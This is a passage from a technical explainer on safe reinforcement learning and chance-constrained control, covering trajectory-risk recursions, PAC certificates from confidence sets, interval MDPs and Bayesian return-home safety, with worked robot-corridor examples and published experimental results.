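Ono and colleagues use a similar recursion, but theirs adds 1 at every unsafe state and continues, so it computes the expected number of unsafe steps. They note that this is only an upper bound on the failure probability. Setting the value of an unsafe state to exactly 1 avoids counting later violations.

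Another way to remove it is to count only the first violation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a marker to the state that equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. Since a trajectory can have at most one first violation, the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly the probability of any violation. For three steps of the corridor, they are 0.02, 0.0196 and 0.019208, which again sum to 0.058808.

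If failure means exceeding a cost budget, the recursion needs to know how much of the budget is left. Suppose the robot wears an airbag that works once, so that after one slip it can climb back and continue, but a second slip destroys it. The state then has to include whether the airbag is still available. With the airbag, a slip leads to the same position without it, so the risk with three steps left is

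0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.0396 = 0.001184.

With two steps left, the risk is 0.0004 if the airbag is intact, because failure then requires two slips in a row, and 0.0396 if there is no airbag.

| Steps left | Risk without the airbag | Risk with the airbag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 6.0% |

Lu and Yi prove that the current state, the remaining budget and the time are enough to compute the violation probability in this way. When costs are not whole numbers, they round the initial budget down and each cost up, so the computed risk cannot be too low, but the method may reject an acceptable policy. For example, with a budget of 1 and a grid of 0.1, three costs of 0.33 add up to 0.99, which is within the budget, but each is rounded up to 0.4, which brings the total to 1.2.

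Continuous states also need to be divided into a grid. For grid-based controllers, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the real system's probability of staying safe can fall below the value computed on the grid. On a regular grid, the bound is proportional to the number of steps and the cell width. The designer can add this bound to the safety probability required on the grid or use smaller cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

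### What the policy has to remember

Computing the risk of a given policy is easier than finding the best policy within a risk limit. The recursion for r is enough to compute the risk of a policy that depends only on the current state and time. The best policy may also have to depend on whether a violation has already happened.

Suppose the corridor has two lanes. The lane along the wall has no risk but uses 2 units of energy per step, while the lane along the edge uses 1 unit and has the 2% chance of a slip. A robot that slips lands on a ledge and climbs back in time for the next step without using extra energy. Any slip counts as a violation, and the limit is ε = 10%.

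A policy that ignores the past can take its first five steps along the edge and the other 15 along the wall, which uses 35 units of energy and has a violation probability of 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. If the robot slips during the first five steps, the episode counts as a violation however cautious the robot is afterwards. A policy that remembers the slip can therefore stay on the edge for the rest of the episode. Its violation probability is still 9.6%, and its average energy use falls to 33.6 units. Its expected number of slips rises from 0.10 to 0.13, because the joint chance constraint does not limit slips after the first.

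Schmid and colleagues (2023) add this memory as a failure flag, which starts at 1 in a safe state, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The probability of a safe trajectory is then the flag's expected final value. Their algorithm gives the controller a reward λ for finishing with the flag at 1. It finds the best policy for that λ by dynamic programming, a backward recursion that also chooses the best action in each state. A larger λ gives a safer policy, so the algorithm searches for the smallest λ whose policy meets the limit.

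The best solution may also involve a random choice. In the corridor, taking five steps along the edge keeps the risk below the 10% limit, but taking six raises it to 11.4%. Choosing the six-step policy in 21.7% of episodes and the five-step policy in the rest gives a risk of 10%. Schmid and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, mixing at most two deterministic policies is enough. The operator has to repeat the random choice for every episode, because a single choice would act like the defect in machine A.

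Without mixing, a controller may have to be much safer than the limit requires. Ono and colleagues planned a simulated Mars landing, using real terrain data, to minimize the distance a rover would drive to its science targets. With a risk limit of 1%, the planned landing point was near one target and the expected drive was 638 metres. With a limit of 0.1%, the landing point moved to safer ground near another target. The expected drive increased only to 645 metres, but the computed risk fell to 0.016%, about a sixth of the limit. No value of the penalty for failure gave a policy with a risk of exactly 0.1%, because the best landing point jumped from one target to the other as the penalty changed.

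### Why expected costs are easier to optimize

A policy's occupancy measure is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers. As Lu and Yi explain, an MDP with expected-cost constraints and known transitions therefore becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with efficient solvers.

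A failure probability is not a weighted sum of this kind, because whether a visit is a new failure depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The two policies for the hot zone, for example, spend the same expected number of steps there, but one enters it 20 times as often as the other. The set of policies that meet the constraint is also generally not convex, so an average of two acceptable action rules can be unacceptable, for instance if each rule passes an obstacle on a different side.

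The failure flag solves part of this problem by making the violation probability an expected value again. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses it to compute policies with linear programs. However, a flag doubles the number of states, and a cost budget with 100 levels multiplies it by about 100. Requiring deterministic policies makes the optimization harder still. For this case, Lu and Yi assume that a suitable solver is available and do not claim that it runs in polynomial time.

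### When failed runs are cheap

The two-lane robot saved energy by no longer acting cautiously after a slip. A controller can also cause the violation. The usual formulation minimizes the average cost of all runs, including failed ones, and a failed run can have a very low cost. A crashed quadcopter, for example, stops using battery power. If the limit permits failures in 40% of runs, the controller can lower the average cost by failing on purpose in some of them. Schmid and colleagues (2023) warned that the optimal policies may choose actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action has a high cost.

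Schmid and colleagues (2026) illustrate the incentive with a single decision between two actions. The first has zero cost and always leads to an unsafe state. The second has a cost of 1 and leads to a safe state half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. Always choosing the second action would give 50% safety at a cost of 1, but the standard solution chooses the first action half the time, which gives exactly 25% safety at an average cost of 0.5. Each run that ends safely still has a cost of 1, so the deliberate failures do not reduce the cost of success.

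They propose optimizing only the cost of safe runs. The new problem gives each trajectory a weight a between 0 and 1, chosen together with the policy:

minimize E[ a · cost ] subject to E[ a · 1(safe) ] ≥ α,

where 1(safe) is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 otherwise, and α = 1 − ε is the required probability of safety. An unsafe run adds nothing to the constraint, so the optimal weight for it is 0, and its cost no longer matters. In the single decision, always trying becomes an optimal solution.

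If a were 1 for every safe run, the controller could lower the average cost by crashing during a high-cost run, since that run would no longer count. The optimal weights therefore also leave out safe runs whose cost is too high. In effect, the controller minimizes the cost of the lowest-cost safe runs that together have probability α. To do this, it has to track the cost so far and whether the run is still safe.

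Schmid and colleagues compared the two formulations on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among obstacles within 15 steps, with a required success probability of 60%. The cost was the total speed the robot commanded. A run counted as unsafe if the robot entered an obstacle area or failed to reach the target in time. Both controllers were computed by dynamic programming, and the table gives the average cost of each over 1,000 simulations.

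| Environment | Formulation | All runs | Unsafe runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | standard | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 |
| Simple | safe runs only | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | standard | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | safe runs only | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | standard | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 |
| Zigzag | safe runs only | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | standard | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 |
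| Balls | safe runs only | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The standard controller's unsafe runs had a cost below 1, although the robot could command a speed of up to 3 in a single step. In most of these runs, the robot stayed near the start and never attempted the journey. The new formulation lowered the cost of successful runs by 1% to 24% in every environment, but raised the average cost over all runs. The averages imply that both types of controller succeeded in 56% to 62% of runs, so the reductions do not come from failing much more often.

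In the environment with the slit, lowering the required success probability only made the robot stay at the start in more of the standard controller's runs, and the successful runs cost the same as before. Schmid and colleagues also solved the new problem with reinforcement learning, which can handle systems too large for a grid. The learned controller's successful runs cost more than those from dynamic programming in three of the four environments, and it did not learn to use the shortcut in the environment with the slit.

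The better formulation depends on the harm a failure does. Schmid and colleagues consider the standard trade-off reasonable for reversible violations, such as an office reaching 26 °C on a summer day instead of the intended 23 °C. For an aircraft, the fuel saved by a crash should not count as a benefit. Their robot test is less clear-cut because it counts both a late delivery and a collision as failures. The standard controller mostly failed by staying put, while the new one failed during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. If only collisions do damage, the new controller could be more dangerous at the same overall failure rate. An engineer can avoid this by setting a separate limit on the probability of a collision.

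## Certifying a policy when transition probabilities are unknown

The backward recursion for trajectory risk requires the true transition probabilities, but a learner usually has only samples. Suppose the robot in the corridor slipped 20 times in 1,000 trial steps. The true slip rate may be 2%, but it may also be 2.5%, which would raise the risk of a 20-step crossing from 33% to 40%. A certificate has to account for both this estimation error and bad luck during the crossing.

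### What each probability ranges over

Let D be the data, π_D the policy the learner chooses from them, and R(π) the trajectory risk of a policy π. The nested guarantee is then

P_D( R(π_D) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As before, the outer probability is over the data, and the inner one, R(π_D), is over a new trajectory. Once the data are collected, π_D is fixed, and its risk is a single number that the designer doesn't know. Computer scientists call guarantees of this form probably approximately correct (PAC).

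*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) sets the same requirement for controllers that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. The controller must succeed with probability at least ρ, and this must hold with confidence 1 − β, so β corresponds to δ and 1 − ρ to ε.

Swapping the values of δ and ε changes the guarantee. With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, up to one data set in 20 may produce a policy with any failure rate, however high, and the rest produce policies that fail in at most 1% of episodes. With δ = 1% and ε = 5%, at most one data set in 100 may produce such an unbounded policy, but the rest may produce policies that fail in up to 5% of episodes.

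Many algorithms can decline to return a policy. The guarantee is then that the probability of accepting a policy with R > ε is at most δ, which does not imply that a fraction 1 − δ of the accepted policies are safe. Suppose engineers apply such an algorithm with δ = 5% to 1,000 systems for which no policy meets the limit. It may certify a policy for about 50 of them, and all 50 certificates will be wrong.

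### From samples to a certificate

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. For each state s and action a, collect n samples of the next state.
2. From these samples, build a confidence set C(s, a) of next-state distributions. The sets must be wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them contains the true distribution.
3. For a candidate policy, run the backward recursion with the most harmful distribution in each set.
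4. Accept the policy only if the resulting risk from the start state is at most ε.

The simplest way to meet the requirement in step 2 is to allow each set a failure probability of δ divided by the number of state-action pairs.

In step 3, let r̄_h(s) be the worst-case risk from state s at step h. Its values in unsafe states and at the final step are the same as for known transitions. In a safe state at an earlier step, where the policy takes action a,

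r̄_h(s) = max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · r̄_{h+1}(s′).

Now suppose the confidence event holds, so that every set contains the true distribution P(· | s, a). Then the worst-case risk is at least the true risk r_h(s) everywhere. The two are equal at the final step. If the claim holds at step h + 1, then in a safe state at step h

r_h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h+1}(s′) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r̄_{h+1}(s′) ≤ r̄_h(s).

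The first inequality uses the claim at step h + 1. The second holds because the recursion takes the maximum over a set of distributions that includes P. An accepted policy therefore has a true risk of at most ε unless the confidence event fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

This proof does not depend on how the learner chose the policy. The confidence event concerns only the transition distributions, so when it holds, the bound is valid for all policies at once, including one the learner picked because the data made it look good.

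Testing whole policies does not have this advantage. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 policies for 60 episodes each, and each policy has a true risk of 5% per episode. Each has a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of having no failures, so about 46 of them will pass. The usual 95% confidence limit on the risk of a policy with no failures in 60 episodes is 4.9%, which is below the true risk of 5% for all 46. The limit is valid for a policy chosen before the test, but not for one chosen because it passed.

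### The corridor with an estimated slip rate

In the corridor, the only unknown is the slip rate, and the most harmful value in its confidence set is the largest. The bound on the trajectory risk is therefore 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the upper confidence limit. For 20 slips in 1,000 independent trials, the result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Slip rate | Risk over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
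| Point estimate | 2.0% | 33% |
| Clopper–Pearson limit, 95% | 2.9% | 44% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 95% | 5.9% | 70% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit, calculated from the binomial distribution, is the slip rate at which 20 or fewer slips in 1,000 trials would have a probability of exactly 5%. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, and gives a limit of 0.02 + √(ln 20 / 2000) = 0.059. This limit is again much looser than the exact binomial one because it must also hold for outcomes with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, whereas a 2% event has a standard deviation of only 0.14.

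The point estimate offers almost no protection against error. With ε = 35%, a designer who relied on it would accept the crossing after 21 or fewer slips. If the true slip rate were 2.2%, the true risk would be 35.9%, which is above ε, but the designer would still accept the crossing about 47% of the time.

The exact limit avoids this but needs more data when the true risk is close to ε. If slips continued at exactly 2%, the robot would need about 2,500 trials to certify a limit of 40% and about 33,000 to certify 35%.

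### Sharing data between states

The corridor calculation assumes that the slip rate is the same at every position. Without this assumption, the designer has to estimate 20 separate rates. Suppose each position had 50 trials and one slip, which again makes 20 slips in 1,000 trials. To keep the probability that any of the 20 limits fails to at most 5%, each limit may fail with probability 0.25%. The Clopper–Pearson limit then rises to 15.3% per position, and the bound on the trajectory risk rises to 96%.

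In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) write the transition probabilities as expressions in a few shared parameters and use the observed frequencies to build a confidence set for those parameters. The resulting models are harder to solve, so the paper encloses the set in simpler shapes, which keeps the guarantee valid. In their tests, the method gave substantially tighter estimates than separate intervals.

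Separate sets also allow combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. Suppose an episode fails only if the wind pushes the robot left at the first step and right at the second. The chance p of a push to the left is the same at both steps and lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the true risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. With separate sets, the recursion can use 0.7 at the first step and 0.3 at the second. It then computes a risk of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which is a valid bound but almost twice as high as necessary.

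A learner can also share data in a factored MDP, where the state consists of several variables that each depend on only a few others. Ten on-off variables have 1,024 joint states, but if each depends on three variables, the learner needs only 10 × 8 = 80 distributions per action. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds a confidence set for each of these smaller distributions. With probability at least 1 − β, the learned policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value from every state. This guarantee also assumes that the model includes every dependence between variables, since a missing one would invalidate the sets.

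### Confidence sets for a cost budget

Lu and Yi apply the same procedure to a limit on total cost. Their episodes have no fixed end, so the budget applies to the discounted total, with a discount factor γ per step. To keep the recursion finite, they stop it after H steps and set aside part of the budget for any later costs. In one of their tests, with γ = 0.95 and a budget of 0.5, they set aside 0.0004, which gives H = 217. They divide the rest of the budget into 1,279 units, using the cautious rounding described for known transitions.

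The worst-case recursion over states, steps and remaining budgets is called a Bellman distributional certificate. The many budget levels do not make estimation harder, because the learner observes the state and action that determine the remaining budget, and only the next state is uncertain. The test has more than four million combinations of state, action, step and budget, but needs only 16 confidence sets.

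Each set contains the distributions p that explain the samples well enough. If P̂ is the vector of observed frequencies, the condition is

KL(P̂ ‖ p) = Σ P̂(s′) · ln( P̂(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ κ,

where κ = [ (d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/δ) ] / n.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p matches the frequencies exactly and grows as the fit worsens. The number d₀ is a known upper limit on how many next states any action can have, and |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. For the corridor, with two possible outcomes and one distribution to estimate, κ is 0.0099. The largest slip rate in the set is then 4.6%, and the bound on the trajectory risk is 61%, between the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding results.

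The order of P̂ and p in the divergence matters for next states that never appeared in the samples. These states add nothing to the sum, so p can give them a positive probability. If all 1,000 samples had led to the same next state, the set would still allow a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−κ) = 0.99% for other states, and the recursion would assign it to the worst state in the model. With the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite for any p that gives an unseen next state a positive probability, so the set would exclude every such p.

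The learner therefore needs to know only how many next states an action can have, while the worst-case successor rule requires the full list. A rare unsafe state uses up part of ε instead of breaking the guarantee.

### The price of a safety margin

A policy whose true risk is exactly ε will almost never pass, because its worst-case risk is usually higher. Lu and Yi therefore compare their algorithm with the best policy that has some room to spare, meaning a risk of at most ε − ρ in the rounded model. The margin ρ affects how many samples the algorithm needs. Up to constants, logarithms and a factor of d₀, the number per state-action pair is

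1 / ((1 − γ)³ v²) + 1 / ((1 − γ) ρ²).

With this many samples and an exact planner, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the original limit ε and earns at most v less than the best policy with margin ρ. The first term is the number of samples needed to estimate rewards, and the second is the number needed because of the margin. Halving ρ makes the second term four times larger. Similarly, in the corridor, moving the limit from 40% to 35% shrinks the gap to the true risk from 6.8 to 1.8 percentage points and raises the number of trials about thirteenfold.

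A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. Let H be the effective length of an episode, 1/(1 − γ), and suppose each step has a failure probability of order 1/H. A change of ρ in the trajectory risk then corresponds to a change of about ρ/H in the failure probability at each step. To detect a change of that size in a probability near 1/H, the learner needs about (1/H) / (ρ/H)² = H/ρ² samples.

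Lu and Yi prove a lower bound that matches the formula up to logarithmic factors when d₀ is fixed. For the safety term, they construct MDPs in which every state has one hidden safe action, only slightly safer than the rest. Any algorithm that reliably returns a safe policy must identify this action in most states.

The upper bound depends on how errors accumulate along a trajectory. In the corridor, if the confidence event holds, the true probability of the next state differs from the estimate by at most √(κ/2) = 0.07. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions over whole trajectories is then at most 20κ, so the estimated and true risks differ by at most √(20κ/2) = 0.31. Adding the one-step error over 20 steps would instead give 1.41, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Using the divergence over whole trajectories is why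 the number of samples grows in proportion to H rather than H².

### When the answer is "unresolved"

The algorithm searches for the best policy whose worst-case risk is at most ε − 3ρ/4. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved". The task may still be possible, since more samples might shrink the confidence sets enough for a policy to pass. According to the theorem, the algorithm returns "unresolved" with probability at most δ if the sample is large enough and some policy has the margin ρ.

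The theorem also makes several strong assumptions:

- The learner can draw next states from any state and action on demand. A simulator allows this, but a real robot would have to go to the edge of the drop and slip there. The guarantee does not cover accidents during sampling.
- The limit d₀ on the number of next states is known and does not grow with the size of the model. Gaussian noise on a fine grid can break this assumption, because one action may lead to very many cells.
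- Rewards and costs are known, and the policies are deterministic.
- A planner can find the best policy that passes the test, at least approximately.

The last assumption is demanding even when the transition probabilities are known. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is efficient in every case. They prove this by turning the knapsack problem into an MDP. In each state, the agent takes or skips one item. Taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity.

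A poor planner reduces the reward but does not invalidate the certificate. The worst-case risk is a valid bound for every policy in the class, so a designer can use any heuristic to find a candidate and then compute its certificate. Setting d₀ too small is more serious, because the confidence sets may then be too narrow for the safety guarantee to hold.

### How the certificates performed

In the first of two experiments, an agent passes through eight states and chooses between a safe and a risky action in each, which gives 256 stationary deterministic policies. The risky action earns more but leads to a bad state with probability between 1.4% and 4%, compared with 0.2% for the safe one. Visiting the bad state within the first 14 steps exceeds the cost budget, and the probability of this may be at most 13%. Lu and Yi ran the experiment 150 times at each sample size, with δ = 0.05 and ρ =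 0.0035.

Limiting expected cost is an alternative to the certificate. If the expected cost is at most ε times the budget, then by Markov's inequality the probability of exceeding the budget is at most ε. This limit is therefore safe but stricter than necessary.

| Samples per state and action | Certificate: runs that returned a policy | Expected cost: runs that returned a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or 1,000 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
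| 2,000 | 30 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| 5,000 | 150 of 150 | 111 of 150 |
| 10,000 or more | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

In 1,830 runs, every policy that the certificate accepted was actually within the limit. Since δ = 0.05 allows the confidence event to fail in one run out of 20, the confidence sets were probably wider than necessary. With 8 million samples per state and action, the average reward was within 0.1% of the best possible, while the expected-cost method earned 11% less. The proof's condition on ρ would require about 30 billion samples per state and action in this example, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many samples a designer needs.

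The second experiment involved controlling a battery in a simulated 14-bus power network while limiting the risk of overloading the lines. With 5,000 samples per state and action, all 60 runs using the certificate found the best policy. The expected-cost method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. But its best policy under the true model earned only 0.2% less, so the certificate's main advantage in this example was needing less data.

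### Interval MDPs

Many researchers in control and verification give each transition an interval of possible probabilities. The resulting model is an interval MDP. The worst-case step in the recursion is then easy to compute. Suppose an action has three possible next states:

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 1 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.03 |
| edge of the path | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
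| middle of the path | 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.82 |

The algorithm first sets the probability of each next state to its lower limit, and these limits add up to 0.85. It then distributes the remaining 0.15, starting with the most dangerous state and raising each one to its upper limit until none is left. The worst-case risk is 0.03 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.05 = 11.6%.

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses interval MDPs for systems with both random noise and uncertain parameters. One example is a drone flying in gusty wind, with a mass known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can provide probabilities for the wind, but nothing indicates how likely each mass is. The controller must therefore work for every mass in the range.

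For a drone whose mass is known only to lie within a range, one method divides the drone's positions and speeds into regions, which become the states of an interval MDP. For each noise sample, it computes a box that contains the outcomes for every mass in the range. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a region gives a lower estimate of the probability of moving there, and the share that touch it gives an upper estimate. If 12,000 of 20,000 boxes lie inside and 15,000 touch, the estimates are 0.60 and 0.75. The method then widens this interval to account for the finite number of samples.

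More noise samples reduce that allowance but do not close the gap between 0.60 and 0.75. Closing it requires a narrower mass range or a finer division into regions. The confidence level covers only the noise samples, so the guarantee does not apply to a drone that weighs 1.5 kg.

All the intervals must be correct together. If each fails with probability at most 2β, then by the union bound the probability that any fails is at most 2βLM for L regions and M actions. Correcting for this widens the intervals only modestly. With 480 regions and 480 actions, one for each region, there are 230,400 intervals. For 20,000 samples and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a single interval.

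Badings and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of ignoring the uncertain mass by removing almost all of the noise and comparing their method with one that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. The drone had to reach a target within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. They called a controller unsafe if its simulated success probability was below the probability guaranteed by its interval MDP. At the ends of the mass range, the simpler method gave unsafe controllers for 6% of the starting states, while the method that included the mass gave none. The same thrust accelerates a 0.75 kg drone a third more than a 1 kg drone, and in simulated flights with the lighter drone, the simpler controller left the safe set. The 20,000 noise samples it had used contained no information about the mass.

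Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, assume that the parameters are known but the noise distribution is not. Using intervals on the transition probabilities, they compute the highest success probability they can guarantee and the highest that the intervals allow. If the first reaches the required level, they accept the controller. If even the second is too low, they conclude that the task is infeasible. Otherwise, they collect more samples. This is more informative than labeling every uncertified case "unresolved", although a finding of infeasibility only rules out controllers that the chosen grid can represent. They also found that intervals gave significantly more robust results than point estimates.

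Each new round adds another chance that the data will be misleading. A cautious designer can divide δ among the rounds, for example by allowing δ/2 in the first, δ/4 in the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ.

### Intervals for unknown dynamics

If part of the dynamics is unknown, a designer can combine an interval MDP with the confidence bounds from safe bandits. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, estimate the unknown part of a robot's motion with a Gaussian process. Its confidence interval gives a range of points where the robot could land without noise. To find the highest probability of landing in a region, they place the known noise distribution at the point in this range closest to the region. For the lowest probability, they place it at the farthest point.

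In this method, δ covers errors in the estimated motion and ε covers the noise. The multiplier for the confidence interval requires a bound on the norm of the unknown function, a weakness the method shares with SafeOpt.

Nazeri and colleagues require less knowledge of the system. Earlier methods often needed separate samples of the noise, which are hard to obtain when the dynamics are unknown. Their method needs only Lipschitz constants and records of a state, an input and the noisy next state. The constants limit how much the next state could have differed if the system had started from a nearby state with the same noise. Each record therefore gives a set of possible outcomes for a whole region, and Clopper–Pearson limits turn the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities. The guarantee again depends on the constants being large enough.

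For tasks with no time limit, a guarantee can depend on whether a probability interval includes zero. A robot that leaves a room with probability at least 0.01 at each step will eventually leave with probability one. If the interval starts at zero, in the worst case the robot never leaves. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend verification to all requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express rules such as "always return to the charger eventually". They find that how classical techniques carry over depends on the structure of the intervals, and they derive guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

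### Certifying only the finished policy

The methods described so far certify the model first, which makes the bound valid for every policy but often much too cautious for the one the designer uses. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses an interval MDP only to design the policy, then certifies the finished policy directly with a separate statistical result, so the intervals do not have to contain the true probabilities.

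Lu and Yi also have a method that certifies only the finished policy. It improves a policy by trial and error, without estimating the transition probabilities, and then tests the result on new episodes. In the eight-state example, the estimated risk over 602,267 test episodes was 12.62%. Adding 0.175 percentage points for sampling error gave 12.79%, which was below the 13% limit, so the policy passed. Its true risk was 12.60%.

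This test is valid because the designer fixed the policy before the new episodes began. If the policy had failed, the designer could not have adjusted it and retested it on the same episodes with the same confidence. A second test would need new episodes and its own share of δ. Confidence sets for the transitions, by contrast, let the designer check any number of policies with the same data.

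## Averaging model uncertainty and chance into one probability

The nested guarantee sets separate limits for a wrong model and for bad luck. A Bayesian can instead combine the two into one probability by averaging a policy's trajectory risk over a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. Suppose an engineer thinks a robot's motor is sound with probability 0.9 and worn with probability 0.1. If the trajectory risk is 1% with a sound motor and 20% with a worn one, the averaged risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

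### The probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. The learner starts in a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T the operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. Let B be 1 if it then reaches home and 0 if it never does, and let P be the unknown transition probabilities, with belief β. The outbound policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

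E_β [ E_{P,π_o} [ E_{P,π_r} [ B | S_T ] ] ] ≥ 1 − η.

The innermost expectation is the chance of getting home from S_T, the state at the time of recall. The middle one averages over the states the learner might be in at that time, and the outer one averages over the belief. The letter η is the largest averaged failure probability allowed. Moldovan and Abbeel call the right-hand side the safety level, so a level of 0.98 means η = 2%.

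The calculations assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. In the Mars experiment, γ was 0.999, so the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. A crash before the recall counts as a failure because the learner can no longer return. Damage that still lets the learner return does not count as a failure, although the same framework can also limit the probability of leaving a fixed safe set.

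### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look more natural. One defines safety by a list of safe states and actions. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other ends in a trap with probability one. The number of visits also matters. If a ledge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, a trip out and back just meets a safety level of 0.98, since 0.99² = 0.9801, but ten crossings don't, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

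The formula requires a single return policy to work on average over all the models. A definition that required only that a way back exists could overstate the learner's safety. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the way home from state B leads through U in one and through L in the other. The learner can be certain that a way back exists, but it has to pick a route without knowing which model is true. If a wrong choice is final, it gets home with probability 0.5.

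The third definition uses the mean model, which replaces each unknown transition probability with its average under the belief. Suppose a rover is about to drive down a slope, and there is a 50% chance that its wheels grip well enough to climb back. Every attempt succeeds if they grip and fails if they don't. In the mean model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so the rover climbs back within ten attempts with probability 99.9%. Under the belief, that probability is 50% however many times the rover tries. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example with two equally likely models, where a policy that repeats one action is safe under the mean model but unsafe under the belief.

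The mean model treats a fixed unknown fact as if it were drawn afresh at every attempt, which turns machine A into machine B. If each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is

E_β[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E_β[p])ⁿ.

The right-hand side is the value computed from the mean model. When each attempt is an attempt to escape, the mean model therefore understates the risk. When p is the chance of an accident at each exposure, the same inequality shows that the mean model overstates the risk of at least one accident. A designer cannot assume that the mean model is a cautious approximation.

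Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) measured the effect in a betting game in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. The average chance of winning a round is 10/11, but the prior leaves some probability that the odds are heavily against the player. The chance of losing all six rounds is 0.00006% under the mean model, which fixes the odds at their average, and 1.9% under the full prior. The researchers had planners maximize the average result in the worst 3% of games. Over 2,000 games, the planner that used the mean model ended with nothing in that worst 3%, while two of the three planners that used the full prior kept almost exactly their 10 units. The third kept only 2.9, and the researchers conclude that its training method is prone to settling on a poor policy.

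### A bound that can be computed

Checking the averaged condition exactly is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. In their MDP, the learner must pass through every clause on its way home, and it can leave each one only through a true statement. The belief gives every assignment the same probability, so the learner has a chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

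The difficulty arises because one unknown variable can affect many transitions. However, the proof only concerns whether the chance of return is above zero. With n variables that chance can be as small as 2⁻ⁿ, so the proof does not show that realistic beliefs are hard to handle with a required chance of return of 0.98.

To get a condition they can compute, Moldovan and Abbeel return to the mean model and add a penalty for each step:

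σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) ],

where p is the mean of P and the sum is over the next states s′. The penalty is the average amount by which the true probabilities fall short of their means. If the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly, σ is zero even when the transitions are random. The penalty therefore covers only ignorance, and the mean model already accounts for chance.

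By the theorem, the mean model's value plus the penalties is at most the true average under the belief, provided the value lies between 0 and 1 in every model. At each step, the mean model's error is the deviation P − p times the value of the next state. Because that value is between 0 and 1, the error is no worse than σ.

One of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds shows how cautious this is. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the robot can climb at most one level at a time. The robot considers a move that would leave it unable to return if an unseen square has one particular height out of the five possible.

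| Calculation | Chance of getting home |
|---|---|
| mean model, with repeated attempts | 100% |
| exact average under the belief | 80% |
| mean model with the penalty | 60% |

The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the mean model needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4. This bound is twice the true failure probability of 20%, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two for their grid experiments. The robot will refuse this move at any safety level above 0.6.

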